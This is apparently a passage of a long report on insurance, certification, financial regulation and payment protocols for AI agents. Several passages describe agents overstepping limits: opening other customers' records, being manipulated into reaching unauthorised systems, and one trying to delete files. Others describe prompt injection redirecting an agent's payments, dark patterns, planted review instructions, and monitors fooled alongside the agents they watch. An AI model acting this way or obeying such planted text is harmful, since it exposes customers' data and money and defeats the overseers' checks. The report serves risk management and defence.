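| Singapore's programme | Tester and client, with IMDA's kits as a guide | AI Verify Foundation | The company that wants the test |

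### Gaps in ordinary business insurance

Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* explains why a retailer's existing business insurance may not cover the refund agent. Cyber insurance usually pays after a security incident or a data breach, and neither has happened if the agent invents a 60-day returns policy that the retailer has to honour. (A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.) Insurance for errors in technology services is a closer match, but it is mostly written on the assumption that a person made the decision.

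Insurers use the term "silent AI" for the uncertainty that arises when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The customer may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim. According to AIUC's founders, the same thing happened with computer risks in the 2000s, and it took years of lawsuits before cyber insurance became a separate product. In July, Rosanes warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026) that disputes over agents may already be forming.

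Some insurers are resolving the uncertainty by excluding AI from coverage. Ropes & Gray reports that AIG and WR Berkley have sought regulators' approval for broad exclusions, including one for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Several insurers say they have no current plans to use the exclusions they have filed. But once regulators approve the wording, an insurer can add it at the next renewal with little warning.

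A startup that sells agent insurance describes a faster retreat by insurers. Y Combinator's *Klaimee insures your AI agents* names Berkshire, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers winning approval for exclusions, and says two standard forms, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, are making such exclusions the default. The forms come from the Insurance Services Office, which is also called ISO but is unrelated to ISO/IEC 42001. They are optional additions to a policy, so the retailer should check its own policy for those form numbers.

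Other insurers cap payouts for AI losses below the policy's normal limit, or require customers to disclose how they use and control AI. These disclosures can affect whether the insurer pays. If the retailer states that an employee approves every refund above $50 and later raises the threshold to $100, the insurer may dispute a claim. The retailer should tell its insurer whenever it changes the agent's operating envelope.

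### Insurance written for agents

A small market in agent insurance has emerged this year. In February, Ross (2026) reported that the startup Testudo was offering AI cover with backing from Lloyd's of London as traditional insurers pulled back. The same month, ElevenLabs announced the first policy based on AIUC-1 certification. The coding platform Lovable followed in August, with cover through Lloyd's. In October, Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* described how Harbor combines insurance with live measurement of an agent's risk.

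Lloyd's is a marketplace of many insurers, so one can tell little about a policy from the Lloyd's name alone. Ropes & Gray finds that insurers there often still refuse to cover risks from large language models because they consider those risks too unpredictable to price.

The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from invented facts, leaked data and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Companies buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurers or give the policy's limit or exclusions.

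Stan (2026) writes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that customers who use a certified agent are insured against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. The retailer should ask its vendor who the policy covers. If the policy names the retailer, the retailer can claim directly. If it covers only the vendor's liability, the retailer may first have to show that the vendor was at fault, which is hard when the retailer set the permissions.

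Suppose the retailer does have a policy that covers the agent's mistakes, with a $10,000 deductible (the part of each loss that the retailer pays) and a $1 million limit.

| Event | Loss | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund for one kettle | $45 | $0 | $45 |
| A night of wrong refunds | $21,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Leak of customers' addresses | $1.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |

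A daily ceiling on refunds would be a cheaper remedy for the second event than insurance. Insurance is more useful for the third, because a spending cap wouldn't limit the retailer's losses from a data leak.

Exclusions could change all three rows. For instance, an insurer might treat a customer's forged photo as ordinary fraud and refuse to pay. Dattani has suggested avoiding some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on a fixed payment, which the insurer would make as soon as the evidence showed that the agent had misbehaved. Such a policy would depend on good execution records.

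### How a test result could change the premium

AIUC's founders say that safer agents should cost less to insure. In Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), Kvist compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. Audit results also affect whether a company can get cover at all, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

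Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents have produced few claims, and the older ones involve less capable systems. Dattani proposes using test attacks to estimate how often an agent will fail and how much each failure will cost. Suppose an agent leaks customer data in 4 of 1,000 test attacks, and the insurer expects 500 real attacks a year at a cost of $10,000 per leak. If real attacks succeed as often as the test attacks, the insurer should expect two leaks a year, costing $20,000.

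expected loss = 0.004 × 500 × $10,000 = $20,000

If 40% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the insurer has to charge $20,000 / 0.6, or about $33,000. Reducing the leak rate by 90% would lower the premium to about $3,300, which gives the vendor a strong reason to fix the problem.

But the test supplies only the first of the three numbers. If criminals try 2,000 attacks instead of 500, the right premium is four times as high, and no test of the agent can predict how many they will try. Real attackers may also succeed more often than the testers did. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host and an investor in AIUC, raised this problem with the founders, citing research by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human attackers got past essentially every defence they faced.

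### Do certified agents fail less often?

No published loss data show that certified AI agents cause fewer losses. AIUC and its insurers don't appear to have released any claims figures, and nobody seems to have compared certified agents with similar uncertified ones.

The closest thing to evidence is Kvist's account of AIUC's own tests. He said that some vendors initially fail up to 25% of certain attacks, and that their failure rates often drop by 90% after they add safeguards. That is a large improvement if it holds up in use, but the figures come from the company that sells the certificate, and they measure performance in tests.

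A proper comparison of certified and uncertified agents would need many of each. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones caused a large loss each year, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, certification might not be the cause, because vendors that seek it may have been more careful to begin with. Small losses would also be missing from insurers' records, because companies often absorb them without reporting them, as Dattani pointed out.

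Insurers could produce better evidence sooner by publishing near misses and small claims along with the test results for the same agents. That would at least show whether agents that do well in AIUC's tests later cause fewer problems.

### When everyone relies on the same tests

In its July response to the FSB, AIUC warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own business, because if AIUC-1 becomes the usual certificate for agents, any gap in its tests will leave most companies with the same gap in their protection.

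Suppose 500 shops use the same certified refund agent, and AIUC's tests don't include a new kind of forged receipt that fools the agent. Fraudsters who discover the trick can use it on all 500 shops in the same week. Each shop may have seen the others' use of the agent as a sign that it was safe, though they all relied on the same tests.

The insurer has the same problem. It can afford to cover many shops because it expects only a few to make a claim in any year. If each of the 500 shops has a $1 million policy, a shared fault could cost the insurer up to $500 million at once. It may therefore limit its total payout for a single cause. The retailer should ask whether its policy has such a limit.

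AIUC suggested that financial firms and their regulators track how many institutions depend on the same model or agent platform. They could also track how many depend on the same tester. A single retailer can't do much about the wider market, but it can write its own test claims without borrowing from AIUC's scenarios, so that its tests are less likely to miss the same problems as AIUC's.

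## Standards for agents in banking and finance

The retailer can decide how much to risk losing on refunds, but its bank has less freedom because a bank's mistakes can cost customers their savings and spread to other banks. Supervisors can ask a bank how its agent works, who approved it and what happens when it fails. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of AI*, drafted in June 2026 and finished in October, gives the most detailed international advice on preparing for those questions.

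### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB wrote one set of practices for all financial firms and all kinds of AI. In the June draft, four practices concern the whole organisation, six concern each use of AI, and two concern security and suppliers. Suppose the retailer's bank has an agent that pays suppliers at business customers' request.

| Practices | Subjects | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
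| 1–4 | Board oversight, accountability, risk management, ability to adapt | Name a senior manager who answers for the agent, and enter it in a list of the bank's AI systems |
| 5–10 | Risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight | Test the agent on invented payment requests, and decide which payments need approval |
| 11–12 | Cybersecurity, outside suppliers | Rehearse a hijacking of the agent, and plan for losing the model it runs on |

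These practices are not binding. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version is still a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI. A credit union that uses AI to draft emails may need only a few of the practices, while a large bank whose agent moves customers' money should probably follow nearly all of them. Following them doesn't excuse a firm from any law. Skadden advises firms to compare their existing controls with the practices and keep a central inventory of their AI.

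The FSB published the draft amid concern about the hacking abilities of advanced models, a concern prompted partly by Anthropic's Mythos (Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*). But as Orrick (2026), another law firm, points out, the FSB did not design the practices for the risks of the most advanced models, although some of the practices would help.

### Judging the agent's actions

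A bank can test a conventional credit model by comparing its predictions with later defaults. The FSB describes testing agents as an unsettled area of research, because the bank has to judge both whether the agent reached its goal and whether its actions were appropriate. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them.

For example, the retailer asks the bank's agent to pay $18,000 to a kettle supplier, and the supplier receives the money the same day. The log shows that the agent couldn't find the supplier's account number, so it searched the records of three other customers who buy from the same company. The payment was correct, but the agent should not have opened those records. The FSB recommends watching for agents that consult more databases or customer records than their tasks require.

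Like IMDA, the FSB prefers firms to set their pass marks before testing, though it concedes that this is harder for agents. For example, a bank can't list every acceptable way for an agent to find an account number, but it can decide in advance that the agent must not access any other customer's records.

In a case DIGIT reports from the final version, a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A tester who checked only whether the files were still there could have missed a failed attempt.

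### Approval, limits and stopping

The FSB's draft describes six forms of human oversight, which a firm can combine.

| Form | Meaning | Possible use for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Payments to a supplier the customer has never paid before |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor the system | Screening thousands of routine payments for odd patterns |
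| Human-on-the-loop | A person checks periodically or steps in where necessary | An invoice that doesn't match the order |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much freedom the agent has | Choosing which customers and countries it can serve |
| Kill switch | People halt or restrict the agent | A sudden tenfold rise in payments |
| Contestability | Customers can appeal | The agent refuses a genuine payment |

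The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft as favouring human-in-command oversight, because people can't review every decision once a bank has many agents. That is reasonable for an agent that sorts documents, but if an agent pays suppliers, a person should still see some individual payments even when the limits are well set.

The draft recommends approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. The final version also calls for more intensive oversight where the risk is higher, The Express Tribune reported. The bank has to turn this into conditions that software can check, such as whether a payment exceeds a set amount. A change to a supplier's bank details should also trigger approval, even for a small payment, because a common fraud is to send a business a genuine-looking invoice with a new account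 number.

For agents that handle money, especially customers' money, the FSB suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a set value. It also suggests keeping a record of the agent's transactions and keeping the agent out of the payment system, so that a person must send each payment. Banks need tighter controls than the retailer because their payments are larger. If the bank's payment agent can send up to $10,000 without approval, makes 30 payments an hour and is checked hourly, the bank could lose $10,000 × 30 = $300,000 before anyone notices. The retailer's maximum loss, calculated the same way, was $1,500.

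A second approver helps less than they would if the two approvers' mistakes were independent. If each missed 40% of bad payments, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, and their mistakes were independent, only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) would get past both. But the second approver can usually see that the first has approved the payment, and may check less carefully as a result. The bank could hide the first decision until the second approver has decided.

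The FSB wants firms to investigate employees who approve everything an agent recommends. It also wants them to investigate employees who keep overriding an agent, since the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal. It recommends giving responsibility for monitoring to staff who didn't build the system. A developer who has spent months on an agent is more likely to see a strange payment as a harmless exception.

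Stopping a payment agent can itself cause harm. If the bank turns it off halfway through a customer's payroll, only some employees will have been paid. The FSB allows for gradual handover to people as well as a full shutdown, but the people taking over need to know exactly which payments have gone out, or they may pay some employees twice. The bank often can't reverse completed payments without help from the bank that received them.

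### When agents deal with one another

Banks are likely to split longer tasks among several agents. One might read a customer's documents, another assess the loan application, and a third write to the customer. Ramasamy S, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, argued that the main risk is in the hand-offs between agents, where information and responsibility can get lost. If the first agent records a couple's joint income as one applicant's salary, the second can make no mistakes of its own and still recommend a loan the applicant can't repay.

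The FSB recommends that firms test interactions between agents before and after deployment, and restrict the agents' contact with outside data and systems until the firm is confident that it is safe. In the loan example, the bank would need to test the whole chain with the original documents, because separate tests would give the second and third agents correct information to start with.

Interactions between agents at different banks are a harder problem, because no single bank can test all the agents involved. In its response to the consultation, the consulting firm RGP said that the draft had overlooked this risk and that agents trading or moving cash between institutions could create feedback loops.

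Suppose two banks lend to each other overnight, and each has an agent that reduces its lending when the other does. One agent cuts its lending by $10 million. If every response is 80% as large as the cut before it, the cuts fade away after adding up to about $50 million:

10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

If each response is 120% as large as the cut before it, the cuts keep growing until one bank stops lending or somebody intervenes. An agent that responds at 120% would be fairly harmless opposite one that responds at 50%, so neither bank can find the problem by testing only its own agent. A central bank or supervisor that can see both sides is more likely to notice it.

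RGP also criticised the draft for expecting AI to do more of the monitoring without discussing how that could fail. If a bank's agent and its monitor use the same underlying model, a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other. The bank can reduce this risk by using a monitor from a different developer and having ordinary software compare account numbers.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

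Many banks buy their models and computing from the same small group of companies. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), this means a supplier can change the model behind a product without adequate notice, and a failure at one company can interrupt services at many banks. The FSB adds that banks using similar models may react to market news in similar ways and sell the same assets at the same time.

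The FSB wants firms to record which AI suppliers they rely on and to have an exit plan for important uses. The plan can involve switching to another supplier or returning to manual work, which may need many employees. If the payment agent handles 2,000 requests a day and an employee needs ten minutes for each, the bank would need about 333 hours of work a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The bank can't rely on manual work as a fallback if it has moved those people to other jobs.

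Switching suppliers is difficult too. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms, told the FSB that major model suppliers each have their own safeguards and logging tools, which don't transfer to a competitor's product. A bank that switched would have to rebuild and retest much of its agent's protection. GFMA (2026) also said that banks may lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms the FSB recommends, and asked the FSB to treat reliance on a few suppliers as a problem for the whole financial system.

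GFMA is right that one bank can't make the market less concentrated. But each bank can decide how much work to give a single supplier, so it still needs an exit plan.

When a supplier won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests extra testing, closer supervision, and limiting the product to less important tasks at first. If those measures aren't enough, the bank can decline to use the product. The FSB says certificates for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 provide some independent assurance about suppliers, but that such tools generally aren't tailored to finance. A document describing how a supplier built an agent may not cover how to connect it safely to a bank's payment system.

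### What respondents disagreed about

The Financial Stability Board (2026) received about 120 responses to the draft, from banks, trade associations, technology companies and individuals. The main disagreement was over how specific the practices should be.

GFMA generally supported the draft but wanted its examples to stay optional. It objected that supervisors might treat a case study or a named security list as an expectation, and that detailed technical rules would soon be obsolete. It asked the FSB to make clear that banks could use their existing risk controls instead of building a separate structure for AI. JPMorganChase also supported practices based on outcomes and proportionate to risk.

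RGP wanted much more detail. The draft allows small firms to apply fewer practices, but RGP complained that it never shows a reasonable minimum, and asked for an example for a small institution. RGP also asked for a separate list of controls for agents, including an identity for each agent, limits on transactions, approval before irreversible actions and a reliable way to stop or undo what the agent does.

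RGP's position is stronger for these basic controls. A transaction limit will still make sense for the next generation of models, and a small bank without an AI department needs to know where to start. GFMA's worry about obsolescence applies more to detailed testing methods, which change quickly. RGP itself suggested putting these in annexes that the FSB could revise separately.

The respondents also disagreed about human oversight. GFMA asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human review, since automatic checks may work better for low-risk tasks. But it wanted more attention to monitoring agents after launch, because their capabilities may change with use. The final version's risk-based triggers allow for both views, though GFMA and RGP could still disagree about whether a $500 payment needs approval.

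AIUC, one of several respondents that sell testing or advice, argued for assessing the whole deployed system. GFMA accepted certificates and audit documents as useful information but opposed making them compulsory.

RGP criticised the evidence most sharply, finding the draft's discussion of risks "far thinner" than its discussion of benefits. The draft cited impressive results, such as a system that identified 95% of bad small-business loans three months early, but didn't give the number of false alarms. That number matters because a system that flagged every loan would identify all the bad ones. The only unfavourable case was a bank that tested a new trading model, found that it didn't consistently beat the old one and postponed it. RGP asked for at least one case in which AI had caused harm after launch. The life insurer's misbehaving agents are a useful addition, but they don't meet that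 request because the insurer found them during testing.

GFMA and RGP largely agreed about the FSB draft's suggestion to adapt human resources procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". RGP thought this was useful for managing logins but could lead firms to assume that agents have an employee's judgement. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB's final version drops the phrase and warns firms that agents "do not reason like humans". DIGIT reports that the revisions also expanded the advice on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

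### Rules with more force

Supervisors in different countries have gone further than the FSB in some areas and not as far in others.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how much testing, oversight and monitoring the firm needs. Firms would have 12 months to comply after MAS issues the final text. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but it can affect how MAS rates a firm's risk management.

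MAS could therefore ask the retailer's bank why it rated the payment agent as medium risk. "A person checks the payments" would be a weak answer if the bank's records showed that the person approved each one within seconds.

American banks have long followed guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Banks keep a list of their models, have people who didn't build them check the theory and data, and compare the models' estimates with what later happens.

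A credit score fits that definition easily, while an agent that reads an invoice and sends a payment doesn't. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. If a lending agent calls an ordinary credit-scoring model, the guidance still applies to the scoring model, but it doesn't cover how to validate the agent that decides when to call that model.

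A US bank that uses agents must still operate safely, follow consumer and anti-money-laundering laws, and manage its suppliers. An examiner could ask for the agent's permissions, the bank's review of the vendor and the records of any mistaken payments. But the bank has less official advice on how to validate an agent well. Ramasamy's objection suggests that extending the old approach wouldn't be enough, because banks tend to validate models one at a time and miss the hand-offs between them.

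Stricter US guidance may not come soon. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter treatment for low-risk AI and was working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation. She also chairs the FSB committee that GFMA addressed its response to.

**US brokers.** The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms and can fine them. Its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a firm has to supervise an agent's work with customers much as it would supervise an employee's. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act without approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that the firm can't reconstruct a decision. It suggested limiting agents' access, tracking their actions and deciding where people should step in.

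The report adds no new duties, but the rules it is based on are binding. If a broker's AI agent told a retired customer to move her savings into a risky fund, FINRA could demand the message, the firm's written procedures for supervising the agent, and evidence that somebody had followed them.

**The United Kingdom.** The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its rules for senior managers make named people responsible for parts of the business. The FCA could ask which manager is responsible for an agent and whether the agent treats some customers worse than others. The manager would still be responsible if a vendor changed the agent's model.

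In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. Firms had complained that they didn't know how the existing rules applied to AI. The Bank of England's model-risk principles are clearer on one point, because they include models whose output isn't a number. But the principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so many smaller firms fall outside them.

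The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding law on financial firms' technology, has applied since January 2025. It covers the systems and outside services that agents use, though it has no separate rules for agents. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and report major incidents. They also need exit plans for services that support important functions.

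A supervisor could ask the bank to show that its payment agent's model supplier is in the register, and that the bank has tested its exit plan. If the agent causes a major incident, the bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it. An agent that deletes payment records could clearly cause such an incident. If an agent pays the wrong suppliers through its own valid login, the incident is harder to classify, because DORA's definition centres on the security of the firm's systems.

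DORA also lets European authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This partly achieves what GFMA wanted, because the authorities can examine a supplier that no single bank could pressure.

| Authority or law | Force for agents | What a supervisor could ask to see |
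|---|---|---|
| MAS proposal | Guidance, once final | Inventory entry, risk rating, test results |
| US model-risk guidance | Doesn't cover agents | Validation of ordinary models that the agent uses |
| FINRA | Binding supervision and record-keeping rules | Messages to customers, written procedures, evidence of reviews |
| FCA | Binding rules that aren't specific to AI | The responsible manager's duties, data on customer outcomes |
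| DORA | Binding law | Contract register, incident reports, system tests, exit plan |

### One bank's onboarding agent

Bank of Singapore, the private bank owned by OCBC, uses an agent to help vet wealthy clients. Before accepting one, the bank has to find out how they made their money and whether the documents support their explanation. In 2025 it introduced the Source of Wealth Assistant, which drafts the report on this. The bank said the agent cut the time needed from ten days to one hour.

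Mistakes in these reports can be expensive. In July 2025, MAS fined nine financial institutions (not including Bank of Singapore) a total of about S$27 million over failures linked to a large money-laundering case. Some of them had not properly checked where their clients' wealth came from. Institutions must make these checks whether an employee or an agent writes the report.

The main harm to prevent is accepting a criminal as a client. A transaction limit would not prevent this, because the agent drafts a report and doesn't pay anyone. The agent instead needs limits on its data and authority: it should see only the files for the client in question, and a person should decide whether the bank accepts that client. Under the FSB's approach, a closer review should also follow certain findings, such as a missing tax return, a client who holds public office or a company sale that appears in no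 official record.

Judging the agent's actions would mean checking the source of each statement in the report. If the report says that a client sold a factory for $30 million, the reviewer should be able to open the sale contract, because a paragraph based only on the client's own account could look as convincing as one based on the contract. MAS might ask for a sample of reports, along with their sources and the changes that reviewers made.

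The bank's headline figure doesn't include how often the agent is wrong, much like the FSB case studies that RGP criticised. Producing a report in an hour instead of ten days is an improvement only if the report is about as reliable. To test this, the bank could take 300 old cases that its experts have already settled, plant a false document in each and count how many the agent accepts. If it accepts none, the upper bound on its failure rate for that kind of forgery is 1% by the 3/n rule. The bank would have to test the reviewers separately, since they may be less suspicious of a finished report than of a pile of documents.

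The bank also needs people who can still write these reports without the agent. RGP gave the example of a loan underwriter who has never worked without AI and may lack the knowledge to challenge it. An onboarding team could have the same problem after a few years of relying on the agent's one-hour drafts. Occasionally writing a report from the original documents would help each employee maintain the skill, and comparing that report with the agent's version would give the bank a small but regular check on both the employee and the agent.

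## Standards for agents that shop and pay

A bank can test its own payment agent and turn it off, but a retailer can't do either to an agent that a customer sends to its website. The retailer also can't see the agent's instructions, so if the agent buys a blender the customer didn't want, the retailer may find out only when she asks for a refund. Her card issuer may see what the agent spent but not what she authorised, according to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS.

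Since 2025, technology companies and card networks have published protocols to supply the missing information, and most of them rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a message and the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

### One purchase from request to receipt

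Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, has the most detailed rules for proving what a customer allowed. It calls a signed permission a "mandate". Suppose a customer tells her agent on Monday to buy a glass blender by Friday for no more than $60, including delivery. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent turns her request into a list of conditions and repeats them back to her.
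2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows her the conditions. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs two linked permissions, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and both expire on Friday.
3. On Wednesday the agent finds a blender for $54. The retailer sends the agent a signed copy of the basket.
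4. The agent signs a purchase request and a payment request for that exact basket.
5. The customer's wallet provider checks the payment request against her conditions and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The retailer checks the basket against her conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the card issuer approves or declines the payment.
7. The retailer signs a receipt for the basket, and the processor signs one for the payment.

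If the customer is still at her screen when the agent finds the blender, she can approve the final basket herself, so nobody needs to check it against earlier conditions.

AP2 requires every check to run in ordinary code, so an agent can't use persuasion to get past the $60 limit. But code can check only precisely stated conditions. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can count the tickets and add up the price, but the customer and the ticket seller may disagree about what "close" means. A seller that is unsure can make the customer come back and confirm.

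The strength of the evidence of consent also depends on who signs it. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs in place of the customer, so the retailer must rely on that company's claim that the customer agreed. The same company may also run the approval screen and the wallet, so one fault could undermine all the evidence.

Another weakness is that the specification makes the agent responsible for not presenting the same permission twice, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could send the blender order to two shops at once, and each would see a valid permission. The wallet provider is best placed to stop the second order, because both payments need a token from it.

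### Permissions that last for months

Spending limits that cover many purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders cost $70, $90 and $85, she has $55 left. A fourth order for $75 would exceed her limit, but the shop sees only a valid card and an order well below $300.

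EMVCo, the technical body that manages the standards for chip cards, proposed a remedy in September. Its draft framework describes "Intent Services", a shared record that shops, banks and other participants could check before, during and after a payment (EMVCo (2026)). The fourth shop could then see that only $55 remained. The record would also reveal a lot about people's shopping habits, so the rules on who can read it will matter.

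American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own EMVCo, so a final specification would probably reach most card payments. For now, the draft places no new requirements on merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*.

### How the other protocols differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies the agent. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet address and the name their software sends, but a visitor can fake both (Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*). Under Visa's protocol, an approved agent signs each request, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key (Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*). VentureBeat reports that the agent also states whether it is browsing or buying and whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and that it can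 include payment details. The agent's statement that it intends to buy is much weaker evidence than AP2's list of the customer's conditions.

Mastercard's Agent Pay lets registered agents pay with tokens instead of card numbers. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, which links a customer's identity to a signed statement of what she allowed the agent to do. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that Verifiable Intent can show different parts of the statement to different parties. For example, the retailer may need to know which blender the customer wanted, while her bank needs only the spending limit. Verifiable Intent can work with AP2 but doesn't require it.

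OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) uses restricted payment tokens. ACP's *Delegate payment* limits each token to one purchase from one merchant in one checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. A thief who copied the token for a $54 blender couldn't use it at another shop. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sets the maximum and the expiry from what the customer selected on screen (OpenAI's *Key concepts*). The payment request has no field for a permission signed by the customer, so the merchant has to trust that OpenAI recorded the customer's choice correctly.

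Several of these companies are now working on a common standard. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for purchases made by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. A common standard would mean that retailers don't have to support several incompatible systems. But the chairs come from companies with products to promote, and small shops are unlikely to have staff free to attend the meetings.

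| Protocol | Agent's identity | Customer's consent | Contents of the basket | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Shows that the agent holds the authorised key, not that it is trustworthy | Signed conditions or a signed basket | Signed by the merchant | Google at first; FIDO is continuing the work |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa-approved agent | Little beyond the intention to browse or buy | Not its main purpose | Visa |
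| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Registered agent | Signed statement of limits | Can be part of the statement | Mastercard; FIDO is developing Verifiable Intent |
| ACP | Merchant can accept or decline each agent | The AI platform's record | Token tied to one checkout | OpenAI and Stripe |

### Who uses them

Partner lists make it seem that agents buy more than they do. AP2 launched with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, and Visa's protocol launched with 12, but a company can support a protocol without processing many purchases through it. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the FIDO Alliance's chief executive writes that Agent Pay is already used for travel, retail and financial planning.

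ACP has had the most public setback. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy from shops without leaving ChatGPT. By March 2026, OpenAI was moving purchases to merchants' own apps within ChatGPT, and Shopify's president said only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools (Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that shoppers were a third as likely to buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website.

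OpenAI tried again on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents can pay without seeing the customer's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. The wallet is available first to US subscribers on the Pro plan.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

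### How shopping agents choose

None of these protocols can show that the agent made a good choice. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." If a misleading page persuades the agent to pay $59 for a blender that another shop sells for $45, the customer overpays by $14 even though every signature is valid.

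Experiments suggest that agents often choose products for poor reasons. In 2025, Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models they tested favoured products in the top row, but they differed in which column they favoured. Agents were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. When a second AI rewrote product descriptions to appeal to the agents, small changes substantially increased some sellers' share of purchases.

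Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a whole market the same year, with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while prompt injection got GPT-4o to send all its payments to the manipulative businesses.

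Ordinary sales tricks also work on agents. Cuvin and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing "dark patterns", which are designs, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance, that steer visitors towards something they don't want. The designs succeeded against agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

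Newer models may do better on all these tests, but the last result is a reason not to assume so. The market simulation also shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal, and retailers can't choose which model their customers use. A price cap limits how much a manipulated agent can waste on one purchase, but it doesn't prevent an agent from consistently buying the first product it sees.

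An honest retailer should check its own pages, because a pre-ticked warranty that a third of human customers miss may get past most agents, and the retailer will then have to handle the returns. It should also check customer reviews for hidden instructions, since a competitor could plant one that sends agents elsewhere.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

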